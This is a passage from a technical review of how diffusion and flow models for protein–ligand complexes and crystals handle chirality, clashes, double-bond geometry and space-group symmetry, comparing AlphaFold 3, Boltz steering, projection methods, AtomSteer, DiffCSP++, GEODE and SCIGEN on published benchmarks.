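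A frame is a rigid body with a position and an orientation. AlphaFold 2 gave every amino acid a frame that carries its backbone atoms, and placed the side chain with torsion angles. RoseTTAFold2NA, which predicts the structures of proteins with DNA or RNA, similarly centres a frame on each nucleotide's phosphate group and builds the other atoms outward along the torsion angles (Zhao, Tram and colleagues, 2026, *Comprehensive evaluation of artificial intelligence-empowered approaches for protein–aptamer complex prediction*). Some diffusion models also add noise to frames or angles. Torsional Diffusion, for example, samples only the torsion angles around a small molecule's rotatable bonds.

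These representations also fix chirality, or handedness. A carbon atom with four different neighbours is a stereocentre, and its neighbours can be arranged in two ways that are mirror images of each other. For a centre c and three of its neighbours a, b and d, the sign of the volume

V = (a − c)·[(b − c) × (d − c)]

distinguishes the two. With c at the origin and a, b and d one unit along the three axes, V is 1. If a and b swap places, V is −1, although all distances among the four atoms are the same as before. A rule about distances alone therefore can't detect the wrong hand, yet a molecule with the wrong hand may not fit its protein. Twisting a molecule around its bonds never changes the sign of V, so a torsion model keeps whatever handedness its template has.

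Torsion angles do not prevent steric clashes, in which atoms that are not bonded to each other come closer than roughly the sum of their van der Waals radii (about 3.4 Å for two carbons). A twist at one bond can swing a distant part of the chain into its neighbour. Independent frames also do not guarantee the bond between one amino acid and the next. AlphaFold 2 therefore needed soft enforcement as well. Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) recall in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* that it needed carefully tuned penalties during training to produce plausible structures. After prediction, a physical energy model corrected the remaining errors.

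### What AlphaFold 3 gave up and what it gained

AlphaFold 3 adds noise directly to atom positions and learns to remove it. Abramson and colleagues chose this approach because they wanted one network for proteins, DNA, RNA, ions, ligands and chemically modified residues, and frames and torsion angles get complicated for arbitrary molecules. Rings are especially difficult because changing one torsion angle breaks the ring open unless others change too. Abramson and colleagues had also noticed that removing most of AlphaFold 2's machinery for handling frames made its predictions only slightly less accurate.

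Abramson and colleagues expected diffusion to produce realistic chemistry without built-in rules. At low noise levels, a network can only reduce its loss further by getting the local geometry right. And because a sampler generates one structure instead of an average of many, bonds should be well defined even where their position is uncertain. This allowed them to drop the torsion angles and the violation penalties. The loss still has a term for bond lengths, but only for the bonds that attach a ligand to a larger chain. It has no term for handedness or clashes.

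AlphaFold 3 was more accurate in almost every comparison. On PoseBusters, a benchmark of 428 proteins with ligands, it placed ligands far better than the classical docking program Vina, even though Vina receives the solved protein structure as input. It also outperformed RoseTTAFold2NA on complexes of proteins and nucleic acids, and the previous AlphaFold on complexes of proteins. These results don't isolate the effect of the representation, because AlphaFold 3 also has a redesigned main network and different training data, and AlphaFold 2 was not a diffusion model. Using raw coordinates clearly allowed the model to handle a wider range of molecules, but how much of the gain in accuracy comes from them is unknown.

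### Error rates from 4% to 86%

AlphaFold 3 receives a reference structure with the correct chirality for each ligand, but Abramson and colleagues still report chirality violations in 4.4% of the PoseBusters benchmark. They also saw clashes, including whole copies of a protein chain lying on top of each other.

Later studies found much higher rates, partly because they counted differently.

| Test | What counts as a failure | Structures considered | Failure rate |
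|---|---|---|---|
| PoseBusters ligands | Wrong handedness | Best-ranked of 25, with a penalty for errors | 4.4% |
| CASP15 targets | Any error on a list of geometry checks | All five samples fail | 26% |
| Carbohydrates | Any stereochemical error found by eye | Every model | 85.8% |

The 4.4% failure rate remained even though the ranking divided a candidate's score by 100 if its ligand had the wrong handedness or clashed with the protein. A clean candidate would almost always have won, so for most of these failures there was probably no clean one among the 25. If candidates failed independently, a 4.4% rate would require each to have an 88% chance of failing. More plausibly, the network gets most ligands right but a few wrong nearly every time. In that case, drawing more samples and discarding the bad ones helps little with the difficult ligands.

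The CASP15 figure comes from *Inference-Time Projection for Physically Valid Biomolecular Diffusion Models* (Qurat-ul-ain, Teh and colleagues, 2026), which used 66 targets from CASP, a recurring structure-prediction contest. Its checks cover clashes between chains and the shape of the ligand as well as handedness, so a structure can fail in more ways than in the PoseBusters count.

In *Physical Implausibility of Carbohydrate Ligands in Results of Deep Learning-Based Cofolding Methods*, Luthfi, Simpkin and colleagues (2026) made 900 models of 15 glycans (chains of sugar units), varying the random seed, the text notation for the molecule and the protein it was modelled with. Only 14.2% of the AlphaFold 3 models were free of errors. Most of the errors were in handedness, but 15.2% of the models had a double bond that should not exist, and 3.9% had flattened sugar rings. Because the 900 models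 cover only 15 molecules, the error rate for carbohydrates in general is much less certain than it would be with 900 independent samples.

Part of the gap arises because carbohydrates have more stereocentres, so errors are more likely even if the network is equally accurate on each centre. A sugar ring can have five stereocentres, so a chain of four sugars can have about 20. If the network gets each centre wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others, it makes at least one error in 19% of ligands with two centres and 88% of these sugar chains.

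Training data probably matter too. Luthfi and colleagues note that only about 5.7% of the structures in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive used for training, contain carbohydrates. They also cite chirality error rates of 30–40% for small-molecule ligands and 51% for peptides built from mirror-image amino acids, which are rare in nature. The best evidence comes from *The MODNAP benchmark set for modeling ribose-based modified nucleic acid* (Fu, Milam and McShan, 2026), which compares common and rare building blocks in the same predictions. Fu and colleagues ran AlphaFold 3 on 1,039 structures that contain chemically modified nucleotides. Ordinary nucleotides passed nearly every geometry test, but only 30.4% of the modified ones passed a test of whether their sugar rings are puckered, as they should be, rather than flat. Even without a rule to enforce it, the network has evidently learned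 the chemistry of molecules common in its training data.

The input format can also determine whether an error appears. When Luthfi and colleagues specified the sugars and the bonds between them explicitly, the stereochemical errors disappeared from all 13 glycans they could test that way. But every predicted structure lacked an oxygen atom at one end of the chain, and two glycans that differ only in the arrangement at that end got identical structures.

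### Steering toward lower energy

Wohlwend, Corso and colleagues (2025), in *Boltz-1 Democratizing Biomolecular Interaction Modeling*, built an open model along the lines of AlphaFold 3 and added soft enforcement during sampling. They call the steered version Boltz-1x. It aims at the distribution

p_target(x₀) ∝ p(x₀)·exp(−λE(x₀))

where p is the model's own distribution and λ sets the strength. The energy E adds up penalties for wrong handedness, wrong arrangement around double bonds, bent double bonds, distorted ligands, clashes, overlapping chains and broken links between chains. Each penalty is flat-bottomed, which means that it is exactly zero within an allowed range and grows outside it. With λ = 1, a structure with energy 3 becomes 20 times rarer relative to a structure with energy 0. Structures that satisfy every rule keep their relative frequencies, as in the worked example with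 one number.

Drawing finished samples and reweighting them would fail whenever valid samples are rare, so the method intervenes along the way:

1. Run several samples, called particles, in parallel, and compute the clean estimate of each.
2. Move every clean estimate a few gradient steps downhill on E before the sampler uses it.
3. At every third step, give each particle a weight of exp(λ(E_before − E_now)), adjusted for the gradient moves.
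4. Draw a new set of particles in proportion to these weights. Particles that are improving get copied, and others disappear.

Ideally, the weights from all steps multiply to exp(−λE) for the final estimate, because each intermediate energy is added once and subtracted once in the exponent. Boltz changes the strength of its penalties during the run, because chains overlap early and bonds go wrong late, so these energies cancel only approximately. Using few particles adds further error.

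On Wohlwend and colleagues' test set, 97% of the top-ranked structures passed all checks with steering, compared with 43% without it and about 58% for AlphaFold 3. Some of the remaining failures may come from a mismatch in thresholds. The clash penalty applies only when two atoms are closer than 0.725 times the sum of their radii, but the check requires at least 0.75 times that sum. Two carbons 2.5 Å apart therefore fail the check, but the penalty doesn't push them apart.

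The gradient moves seem to account for most of the method's effect. In *AtomSteer*, Cai, Jäger and colleagues (2026) switched off resampling in the steered version of the newer Boltz-2, and the share of valid structures fell only from 91.7% to 90.7%. So the method behaves much more like ordinary guidance than the target formula suggests.

Qurat-ul-ain and colleagues found that steering took roughly 1.7 to 2.1 times as long as running plain Boltz-2, and nine of 966 targets ran out of memory on an 80-gigabyte processor. They also show two proteins for which all five steered samples agreed on a clean but wrong position for the ligand. In one, the best sample was 11.16 Å from the experimental position, against 1.37 Å without steering. Copying the best-looking particles can plausibly cause this agreement, but two selected examples don't establish how often it happens. Average accuracy was about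 the same with and without steering.

### A projection layer with fine-tuning

Chen, Guo and colleagues replaced the penalties with a projection in 2025. Their Gauss–Seidel solver corrects one constraint at a time, starting each correction from the positions produced by the previous one. For example, if three atoms lie on a line at 0, 0.8 and 1.8 and neighbours must be at least 1 apart, correcting the left pair moves the atoms to −0.1, 0.9 and 1.8, which leaves the right pair 0.1 too close. Correcting that pair leaves the left one 0.05 too close. The violation halves with each correction, so it becomes negligible after a few rounds. Convergence is less predictable in a crowded protein, where many constraints interact.

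The solver is differentiable, so Chen and colleagues could fine-tune the network through it. The network then learns to produce structures that are accurate after the projection moves their atoms. Qurat-ul-ain and colleagues say the resulting method is fast, needing only two sampling steps, and guarantees validity, but is less accurate. They could not compare it directly with their own method because no trained version was public.

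Fine-tuning makes the repair specific to one network. Chen and colleagues had found that the projection reduced accuracy without fine-tuning. In Cai and colleagues' test on Boltz-2, however, the projection without fine-tuning raised validity from 51.0% to 87.1%, and 64.2% of ligands were within 2 Å of the experimental position, slightly more than the 63.2% for the plain model. The two findings need not conflict, because ligand placement is only one part of accuracy.

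### Small corrections after the noise stops

Qurat-ul-ain and colleagues leave the network unchanged and correct the clean estimate with simple formulas that need no solver. For clashes, the method finds pairs of atoms in different chains that are closer than 0.85 times the sum of their radii and pushes the 200 worst pairs apart. By this rule, two carbons should be at least 2.89 Å apart, so a pair at 2.3 Å is 0.59 Å too close. In the version for Boltz-2, one correction removes a quarter of that overlap, so each atom moves about 0.07 Å. No atom may move more than 0.45 Å in total.

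Other formulas repair the ligand by pulling bonds and angles back into an allowed range, pushing apart atoms that clash within the molecule, and flattening aromatic rings. To change the handedness of a stereocentre, the method moves its atoms along the gradient of the volume V. As V goes from −1 to 1, it passes through zero, where the centre is flat and the network could easily return it to its original handedness. The correction therefore continues until V is safely past zero, even if that takes several sampling steps.

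Timing turned out to be crucial. AlphaFold 3 and its relatives use 200 sampling steps, and as long as the noise level c is above 1 Å, they add fresh noise before each denoising step. This raises the noise level from c to 1.8c, which takes noise with a standard deviation of

√(1.8² − 1)·c ≈ 1.5·c

or at least 1.5 Å in every coordinate. A correction of at most 0.45 Å is lost in it. After step 154, the sampler adds no more noise. By then the structure has nearly settled, and the clean estimate moves by less than 0.1 Å over all the remaining steps. Qurat-ul-ain and colleagues compared different windows on 134 difficult targets. Correcting only while fresh noise was still coming in gave valid structures for 2% of them, and correcting only in the last 40 steps gave 100%. Correcting from the very beginning also gave 100%, so early corrections are useless here but do no harm.

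Late corrections are enough here, unlike for the microstructure images, because the changes are small. Fixing a clash between two chains that are already in the right place requires a shift of a fraction of an ångström.

The network largely undoes even the late corrections. Qurat-ul-ain and colleagues found that about 92% of the removed overlap came back in the next clean estimate. But the 8% that stays removed adds up. Over the 40 steps, the overlap in the network's estimates before correction fell by 80%, which takes a compounded reduction of only about 4% per step. In matching runs without correction, it rose by 12%. The network gradually adapts the rest of the structure to the corrections.

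Correcting structures after sampling loses this benefit. A single pass over finished structures made only 22% of the difficult targets valid. Forty passes made 90% valid but lowered accuracy from 0.81 to 0.79 on the LDDT, a score from 0 to 1 that compares distances between nearby atoms with the experimental ones. A standard program for minimising geometric errors did somewhat worse. On 42 targets without ligands, it raised validity from 59.5% to 88.1% but lowered the LDDT by 0.022, and the structures that had been most accurate lost the most.

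Qurat-ul-ain and colleagues tested the method on Boltz-2 and on OpenFold-3, a separate reproduction of AlphaFold 3. The table shows the share of targets with a valid structure.

| Benchmark | Targets | Boltz-2 | OpenFold-3 | Either model with corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASP15 | 66 | 69.7% | 81.8% | 100% |
| CASP16 | 52 | 53.8% | 69.2% | 100% |
| PoseBusters, single chains | 134 | 94.8% | 85.8% | 100% |
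| PoseBusters, complexes | 164 | 50.0% | 58.5% | 100% |
| Boltz test set | 541 | 60.8% | 67.8% | 100% |

Accuracy hardly changed, with average LDDT within 0.001 of the uncorrected models. The formulas need no gradients or extra passes through the network, so running time rose by at most 3% on the typical target and memory use stayed the same.

### Valid by which checklist?

The 100% result is strong, but it counts a target as valid if at least one of its five samples passes. In a closer look at four difficult targets, one of the 20 corrected structures still had clashes. Someone who generates a single structure therefore has to run the checks and sometimes generate another. The checks take little time and don't require the true structure. Qurat-ul-ain and colleagues say that their method reaches validity empirically and does not guarantee it.

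The checklist also closely matches the corrections. Both cover clashes between chains, as well as the ligand's bond lengths, angles, internal clashes, flatness and handedness, but omit strain from unfavourable torsion angles, the geometry of the protein backbone and the position of hydrogen atoms. The tolerances are also generous. The correction for bond lengths allows 24% beyond the limits from RDKit, a standard chemistry program. If RDKit's upper limit for a bond is 1.5 Å, the method corrects the bond only when it exceeds 1.86 Å, a length chemists would reject.

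Qurat-ul-ain and colleagues also looked for damage that the checklist doesn't cover. The packing of the atoms and the typical bond lengths and angles in the protein chains barely changed. But the median of each structure's largest bond error rose from 0.070 to 0.114 Å, presumably because the clash formula doesn't account for the bonds of the atoms it moves. They removed the ligands before this analysis, so the lenient checklist is the only test of the ligands' geometry.

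Results for carbohydrates show that errors can be common when no penalty targets them. Luthfi and colleagues ran Boltz-1x on the same glycans as AlphaFold 3. The share of models without errors was 77.4% with Boltz-1x, up from 14.2% with AlphaFold 3, and chirality errors fell to 1%. But improper configurations of a sugar unit, which they counted separately, rose from 0.9% to 22.1%. Most were in sialic acid, a sugar with an unusually complex structure. Boltz-1x penalises wrong handedness and unrealistic distances between a ligand's atoms, but has no penalty aimed at the overall shape of a sugar unit. The sampler may therefore have lowered its energy by distorting the sugar in ways that these penalties allow. The experiment does not prove this, because it compares two different networks and has no Boltz-1 run without steering. A program that checked only the items Boltz-1x penalises could have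 missed many of these errors.

In *HighRes_Builder*, Han, Mei and colleagues (2026) gave descriptions of 3,179 rare amino acids to AlphaFold 3. They report an acceptance rate of 100%, but this means only that every run finished and produced a structure. Of these structures, 72.44% met all five of the paper's basic criteria for bond lengths and angles.

### Double bonds that were right only in name

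Atoms cannot rotate freely around a double bond. The groups at its two ends lie either on the same side (Z), with a torsion angle close to 0°, or on opposite sides (E), with an angle close to 180°. Boltz steering penalises only angles that are more than 30° off. This is enough to prevent a mix-up of E and Z, and so to pass a check of the E/Z label alone, but a bond that is 20° off also passes that check without a penalty, even though it is badly twisted.

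Cai and colleagues built StereoBench, a benchmark of 1,103 protein–ligand complexes whose ligands contain at least one such double bond. For most steering methods, over 99% of the structures had the correct E or Z label. But only 59.5% of the ligands from Boltz steering had all their double bonds within 10° of the experimental angle, compared with 59.6% for plain Boltz-2. The median error was about 6° in both cases, well inside the range where the penalty is zero.

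Their method, AtomSteer, moves atoms in different ways depending on the error. The angle of a double bond depends on four atoms, but moving only those four would distort the bonds around them, so AtomSteer rotates the whole group attached to one end as a rigid piece. When a ligand clashes with the protein, AtomSteer can shift the entire ligand. It corrects bond lengths and small leftover errors by moving individual atoms with a damped Gauss–Newton method, which solves a linear approximation of the constraints in each round while keeping the movement small.

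Like the closed-form method, AtomSteer corrects the clean estimate and then lets the sampler continue. It limits the size of each correction and checks that it doesn't damage the surrounding geometry. If a correction fails this check, AtomSteer discards it and keeps the network's estimate, so a violation can remain.

| Result on StereoBench | Boltz-2 | Boltz steering | Gauss–Seidel, not fine-tuned | AtomSteer |
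|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the PoseBusters checks | 51.0% | 91.7% | 87.1% | 93.4% |
| Ligand within 2 Å of experiment | 63.2% | 64.5% | 64.2% | 64.7% |
| All stereocentres correct | 51.7% | 85.3% | 85.1% | 85.1% |
| All double bonds within 10° | 59.6% | 59.5% | 58.1% | 79.1% |
| All of these together | 25.4% | 36.5% | 36.1% | 45.2% |

The improvement for double bonds was about the same on 177 complexes published after Boltz-2's training data ended, so it does not depend on the network having seen the structures during training. However, crystallographers usually restrain double bonds to be flat when they fit a ligand to their measurements, so part of the agreement may come from applying the same rule to both the predicted and experimental structures.

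AtomSteer also works on small molecules without a protein, where the goal is to generate the full range of shapes, or conformers, that a molecule takes. With the flow matching model ET-Flow, it raised the share of valid conformers from 93.17% to 96.93% and lowered the median error in the distribution of double-bond angles from 8.94° to 2.15°. Errors in computed properties such as the energy and the dipole moment fell by 10% to 36%. These properties were not among the constraints, so the smaller errors are better evidence of real improvement than a higher score on the constraints. The generated conformers covered slightly fewer of the reference shapes, 79.01% instead of 79.93%. The same framework can impose symmetry on crystals.

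### Valid structures that are wrong

A structure is valid if it obeys the rules of chemistry and correct if it matches the real molecule. Steering and AtomSteer raised validity on StereoBench by more than 40 percentage points, but the share of ligands in the right place rose by less than two points. More than a third of the ligands were still in the wrong place.

On the PoseBusters benchmark, plain Boltz-2 placed 83.7% of ligands within 2 Å and passed the validity checks for 79.1%, but did both for only 66.1%. If these rates all refer to the top-ranked structures, the ligand was in the right place in about 84% of the valid structures and the same share of the invalid ones, so passing the checks gave no information about placement. AtomSteer raised the share that was both valid and correctly placed to 84.1%, almost entirely by repairing structures that already had the ligand in the right place.

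Fu and colleagues found the opposite combination in nucleic acids. Depending on the type of molecule, 80% to 97% of the AlphaFold 3 models had atoms within an average of 2.5 Å of their experimental positions. Yet only 10.5% of the models for DNA alone, and 45.7% of those for RNA bound to protein, passed all geometry checks on the modified nucleotides. A few misshapen rings barely change an average over thousands of atoms. Such a model can be good enough to show how a protein binds its DNA but useless as the starting point for a simulation, where a single severe overlap between atoms can produce an enormous force.

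Handedness lies somewhere between the two ideas. In one of Abramson and colleagues' examples, AlphaFold 3 produced the α form of glucuronic acid, a sugar-like molecule, when the ligand should have been the β form. Both are real compounds with sensible bonds and angles, so the error can't be detected from geometry alone, only by comparing the output with the molecule the user requested. This kind of mistake is easy to catch because the request is known in advance.

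No such comparison is available for the protein's shape. Cereblon, a protein that several cancer drugs target, is open when nothing is bound and closes around a ligand. AlphaFold 3 predicted the closed form both with and without a ligand. The closed form is a valid structure, so none of the corrections described here would change it.

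## Crystals with a required symmetry or lattice

A crystal is a small group of atoms that repeats in every direction. Most known inorganic crystals are also unchanged by certain rotations or reflections, and these further symmetries affect how the material behaves. A cubic crystal, for example, responds equally strongly to an electric field from any direction. Symmetry requires exact equalities, so any error in atom positions breaks it, whereas small errors rarely change a ligand's handedness. A model that generates plain coordinates is therefore at a disadvantage.

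### A symmetric pattern worked by hand

The unit cell is the box that repeats to form the crystal. Three edge lengths and three angles describe its shape, and fractional coordinates give each atom's position as fractions of the edge lengths. Coordinates of 0 and 1 are equivalent because they mark the same place in neighbouring cells. The space group is the set of all moves that map the crystal onto itself. There are 230 kinds of space group in three dimensions, and the simplest, P1, contains only shifts by whole cells.

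*Space Group Constrained Crystal Generation* (Jiao, Huang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the idea with p4mm, a flat pattern on a square cell with quarter turns and mirror lines. For an atom at (0.1, 0.2), the symmetry allows swapping the two coordinates and changing the sign of either one, where −0.1 is the same as 0.9. This gives eight positions, which must all hold the same kind of atom. An atom at (0.2, 0.2) has only four, because swapping equal coordinates changes nothing. Crystallographers call these classes of sites Wyckoff positions.

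| Where the first atom sits | Atoms in the cell | Numbers free to vary |
|---|---|---|
| No special place, such as (0.1, 0.2) | 8 | 2 |
| On a diagonal, such as (0.2, 0.2) | 4 | 1 |
| Middle of an edge, (0.5, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| Centre of the cell, (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0 |

A crystal with one atom in general position, one on a diagonal and one at the centre, plus all their copies, has 13 atoms and 26 coordinates, only three of which are free. A model that generates all 26 separately has to satisfy more than 20 exact equalities, while one that generates only the three free coordinates and then copies the atoms cannot break the symmetry. If noise moves the atom in general position from (0.1, 0.2) to (0.13, 0.18), its seven copies move with it. The independent atoms form the asymmetric unit, and *AI4X Roadmap* (2025) compares copying them to unfolding a paper snowflake after cutting it.

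### What models learn from symmetric examples

DiffCSP, an early diffusion model for crystals, adds noise to every atom independently. *A Practitioner's Guide to Materials Theory and Computation* (2026) lists the model's strong tendency to generate crystals in P1 among its major problems. In *GEODE*, Lou and Ganose (2026) found the same tendency in a later model, MatterGen. With a tolerance of 0.01 Å, 82% of MatterGen's crystals were in P1 and fewer than 1% were cubic. In a larger dataset, 1.2% of the training crystals were in P1, compared with 40.0% of MatterGen's output and 99.5% of that of another model, Chemeleon 2.

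The strict tolerance accounts for some of this, since a crystal whose atoms are 0.05 Å out of place counts as P1. But requesting a symmetry doesn't reliably produce it either. MatterGen takes a space group as a label and uses classifier-free guidance to steer towards it, and Lou and Ganose cite studies in which it reached the requested group only 10–20% of the time.

Standard benchmarks can miss such failures. In crystal structure prediction, the model receives a chemical composition and must find the known structure. Cai and colleagues tested several models on 9,046 crystals and checked the space group as well as the usual structure match. The table shows the results for the first attempt.

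| Model | Structure matches | Space group correct | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffCSP | 52.21% | 47.56% | 41.50% |
| CrystalFlow | 62.15% | 3.06% | 1.64% |
| OMatG | 63.50% | 1.86% | 0.63% |
| FlowMM | 62.45% | 51.66% | 45.18% |

The matching test has loose tolerances for distances and angles, so a slightly distorted crystal passes, but the space-group test allows errors of only 0.1 Å. CrystalFlow and OMatG may have left small position errors because they used only 100 and 210 sampling steps, compared with 1,000 for DiffCSP and FlowMM. This is a guess, since the models differ in other ways too. Whatever the cause, models trained on the same collection of crystals can match structures about equally well and still differ greatly in symmetry.

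### Building the symmetry into the model

Jiao and colleagues' model, DiffCSP++, generates only one atom per Wyckoff position and copies the rest. If symmetry confines an atom to a line or plane, the model projects the noise onto that line or plane. An atom at a fixed point gets no noise.

The cell also has to fit the symmetry. DiffCSP++ describes its shape by a symmetric matrix

S = k₁B₁ + … + k₆B₆

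where the B's are fixed matrices. The matrix exponential of S gives the cell, up to a rotation. Any values of the six k's produce a cell with positive volume, and each symmetry requirement fixes some of them. A cubic cell, with equal edges and right angles, has k₁ to k₅ equal to zero, so only k₆, its size, can vary. The model adds noise to the free numbers and leaves the others alone.

This guarantees the symmetry, but someone has to supply the space group and the occupied Wyckoff positions. *SymADiT* (2026) explains that DiffCSP++ takes both from a training crystal, which it uses as a template. DiffCSP++ can put new elements and distances into a known arrangement but cannot generate a new one.

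Levy, Panigrahi and colleagues (2025), in *SymmCD*, criticise this copying of symmetry from a database. Their model learns to generate the asymmetric unit together with the symmetry of each site, which determines the Wyckoff positions. Lou and Ganose's own model, GEODE, similarly generates a template and then fills it in. Of 10,000 GEODE crystals, 98.4% had exactly the space group of their template. The other 1.6% had additional symmetry, which the guarantee allows. Working with one atom per group of copies also tripled GEODE's generation speed, so hard enforcement reduces computation here.

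The drawback is lower-quality crystals. Materials scientists measure stability by the energy above the hull, the energy a material would release by turning into the most stable mixture of known compounds with the same overall composition. Lou and Ganose call a crystal metastable if this energy is positive but at most 0.1 electronvolts per atom. They compared models trained on the same dataset and assessed the crystals without first relaxing them (letting the atoms settle into a nearby energy minimum).

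| Model | Symmetry built in | Metastable | Metastable, unique and new | Mean energy above hull (eV per atom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffCSP | No | 29.8% | 8.50% | 0.275 |
| DiffCSP++ | Yes | 26.4% | 4.96% | 0.410 |
| SymmCD | Yes | 18.6% | 2.36% | 0.876 |
| GEODE | Yes | 41.9% | 11.92% | 0.196 |

DiffCSP++ extends DiffCSP with built-in symmetry, so these two rows are the closest thing to a controlled comparison, and the added symmetry made the results worse. SymmCD did worse still, although *AI4X Roadmap* describes it as comparable to earlier models at producing stable materials.

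Lou and Ganose suggest that atoms restricted to lines and planes have fewer ways to reach a low energy, and that highly symmetric crystals share a small number of basic arrangements, which makes new ones rarer. GEODE's results suggest that design choices also contribute. Most models add noise in fractional coordinates, so the same noise moves atoms further in a large cell than in a small one. GEODE measures noise in ångströms, and switching it to fractional noise lowered the share of metastable, unique and new crystals from 11.9% to 9.3%. After relaxation, GEODE reached 16.4%, ahead of MatterGen at 15.0% but behind the best model without built-in symmetry, Crystalite, at 22.6%.

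Built-in symmetry also combines well with soft guidance. Lou and Ganose used cubic templates to make the electrical response equal in all directions, and guided the size of that response, the permittivity, towards a target. Every crystal stayed cubic. For targets of 2, 5, 10 and 15, the median predicted permittivities were 2.1, 6.2, 10.5 and 12.2. The model that made these predictions also supplied the training labels, so simulations might give different values.

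If a template doesn't suit the chosen elements, the sampler cannot change it partway through generation. *DynaCrys* (2026) therefore lets the space group, the occupied positions and the elements all change during generation.

### SCIGEN: overwriting part of the crystal at every step

For some materials, the arrangement of a few atoms matters more than the symmetry of the whole crystal. Physicists look for exotic magnetic states in materials whose magnetic atoms form flat triangular, honeycomb or kagome patterns (a kagome pattern is made of triangles joined at their corners). *Structural constraint integration in a generative model* (Okabe, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) introduces SCIGEN, a method that fixes such a pattern and has an already trained DiffCSP generate the rest of the crystal.

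For a kagome layer whose neighbouring atoms are a distance d apart, two cell edges must have length 2d and meet at 120°. Magnetic atoms go at (0, 0), (½, 0) and (0, ½) in the plane. The third edge and all other atoms remain free. A mask m equals 1 for the fixed numbers and 0 for the free ones, and sampling goes as follows:

1. Choose the pattern, one of ten magnetic elements, the distance d and the total number of atoms. Build a crystal Mᶜ₀ that contains the pattern.
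2. Start with pure noise for the whole crystal.
3. Apply one denoising step to the current crystal Mₜ, which gives Mᵘₜ₋₁.
4. Separately, add noise to the target Mᶜ₀ until it has the same noise level, which gives Mᶜₜ₋₁.
5. Combine the two: Mₜ₋₁ = m·Mᶜₜ₋₁ + (1 − m)·Mᵘₜ₋₁.
6. Repeat lines 3 to 5 until no noise is left, after 1,000 steps.

The target has no noise in the last step, so the finished crystal contains the pattern exactly. The method needs no solver or retraining. The free atoms can adapt to the pattern because the network receives a noisy version of it at every step.

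Okabe and colleagues also say they have proved that SCIGEN samples correctly from the original model's distribution, conditioned on the pattern. That cannot hold for every diffusion model. In Gupta and colleagues' example with one-way functions, if overwriting sampled exactly, it would recover the secret s from f(s), which is supposed to be infeasible. The error arises because the sampler generates the free atoms using a noisy copy of the pattern instead of the pattern itself. Early in the run, the noise hides the pattern almost completely, so the free atoms take shape with little information about it. Okabe and colleagues checked that the elements and their combinations still resemble the original model's output, but this does not test whether the free atoms have the right distribution for a given pattern.

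### From ten million candidates to two compounds

SCIGEN produces candidates in bulk, and a series of filters then reduces their number.

| Stage | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Generated crystals | 10.06 million | |
| Passed four quick stability checks | 1.01 million | 10% of those generated |
| Selected for quantum-mechanical simulation | 26,000 | 2.6% of those that passed |
| Completed the simulation | 24,743 | 95% of those selected |
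| Reached an energy minimum within 150 steps | about 13,800 | 53% of those selected |
| Led to a synthesised compound | 2 | |

*Structural Constraint Integration in Generative Model for Discovery of Quantum Material Candidates* (Okabe, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the work, describes the four checks. The first requires that the electric charges can balance. The second rejects cells in which the atoms' combined volume exceeds 1.7 times the cell's volume. The last two are neural networks. One predicts whether the energy above the hull is below 0.1 electronvolts per atom and is right 83% of the time. The other recognises distorted structures with 99% accuracy.

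When stable crystals are rare, a check with 83% accuracy can still pass mostly unstable ones. If 5% of the crystals reaching that check were truly below the threshold, and the check were equally accurate for crystals above and below it, about four in five of those it passed would actually be above the threshold.

Reaching an energy minimum also does not prove that a crystal is stable, because it can still have far more energy than competing compounds. The simulations in the 2024 version kept each crystal's symmetry fixed while the atoms moved, so they could not reveal whether a crystal would lower its energy by becoming less symmetric. They also left out magnetism, although the aim was to find magnetic materials. A separate classifier later labelled 41% of the simulated structures as magnetic.

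Okabe and colleagues chose two compounds predicted by SCIGEN, TiPdBi and TiPdSb, for laboratory testing. This led them to two new compounds, TiPd₀.₂₂Bi₀.₈₈ and Ti₀.₅Pd₁.₅Sb, whose proportions of elements and crystal symmetry differ from the predictions. They state that these experiments are not direct validations.

Few generated crystals pass later checks even when symmetry is built into the model. *AI Uses Crystal Symmetry to Find New Antiferromagnets for Spintronics* (Osama, 2026) describes a symmetry-aware model that generated 110,000 crystals, of which 80 were highly symmetric magnetic candidates. Calculations confirmed that four of these were stable.

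### AtomSteer: completing a symmetry that is almost there

AtomSteer, which corrects the clean estimate and rejects harmful corrections, can impose symmetry even when the space group is not specified. Cai and colleagues applied it to the flow matching model FlowMM. AtomSteer searches for approximate symmetries in the predicted crystal, at tolerances from 0.05 to 0.30 Å, and selects the most symmetric group that it can reach with small movements. It then projects the atoms and the cell onto that group. For example, if a mirror should map position x to 1 − x but the two atoms it links are at 0.21 and 0.77, the projection moves them to the nearest symmetric pair, 0.22 and 0.78.

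In structure prediction, AtomSteer raised the share of first attempts with both the right structure and the right space group from 45.18% to 52.54%. The match rate barely changed (from 62.45% to 62.26%), so the gain came from repairing symmetry in crystals that were already nearly right. When Cai and colleagues also supplied the general type of cell, which X-ray measurements can often provide, the share with both right rose to 54.95%.

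AtomSteer raised the share of new FlowMM-generated crystals with symmetry beyond the two simplest groups from 71.47% to 77.91%. It also reduced the largest force on any atom in 74.5% of cases, a sign that the corrected crystals were closer to equilibrium. But it does not guarantee symmetry, because it leaves a crystal unchanged when it finds no suitable group.

### Rare patterns and the share of stable crystals

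Forcing a pattern that the model would almost never produce has a very different effect. Cai and colleagues tested AtomSteer on the same task as SCIGEN and applied SCIGEN's four stability checks to the outputs of both. Each row covers 1,000 attempts.

| Pattern | Method | Has the pattern | Passes the checks | Both | Has the pattern after relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kagome | FlowMM alone | 0.1% | 45.2% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
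| Kagome | SCIGEN | 98.3% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 10.3% |
| Kagome | AtomSteer | 98.8% | 11.4% | 10.9% | 10.5% |
| Honeycomb | FlowMM alone | 0.0% | 47.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Honeycomb | SCIGEN | 98.4% | 7.4% | 7.4% | 13.1% |
| Honeycomb | AtomSteer | 99.2% | 8.5% | 7.7% | 9.4% |
| Triangular | FlowMM alone | 0.1% | 61.4% | 0.1% | 2.5% |
| Triangular | SCIGEN | 97.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 31.5% |
| Triangular | AtomSteer | 96.6% | 33.1% | 30.7% | 86.4% |

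With the same network, imposing a kagome pattern cut the share of crystals that passed the checks from 45.2% to 11.4%. SCIGEN's rates were even lower, but it runs on DiffCSP, and we can't tell how much of the drop comes from the pattern without results for DiffCSP alone.

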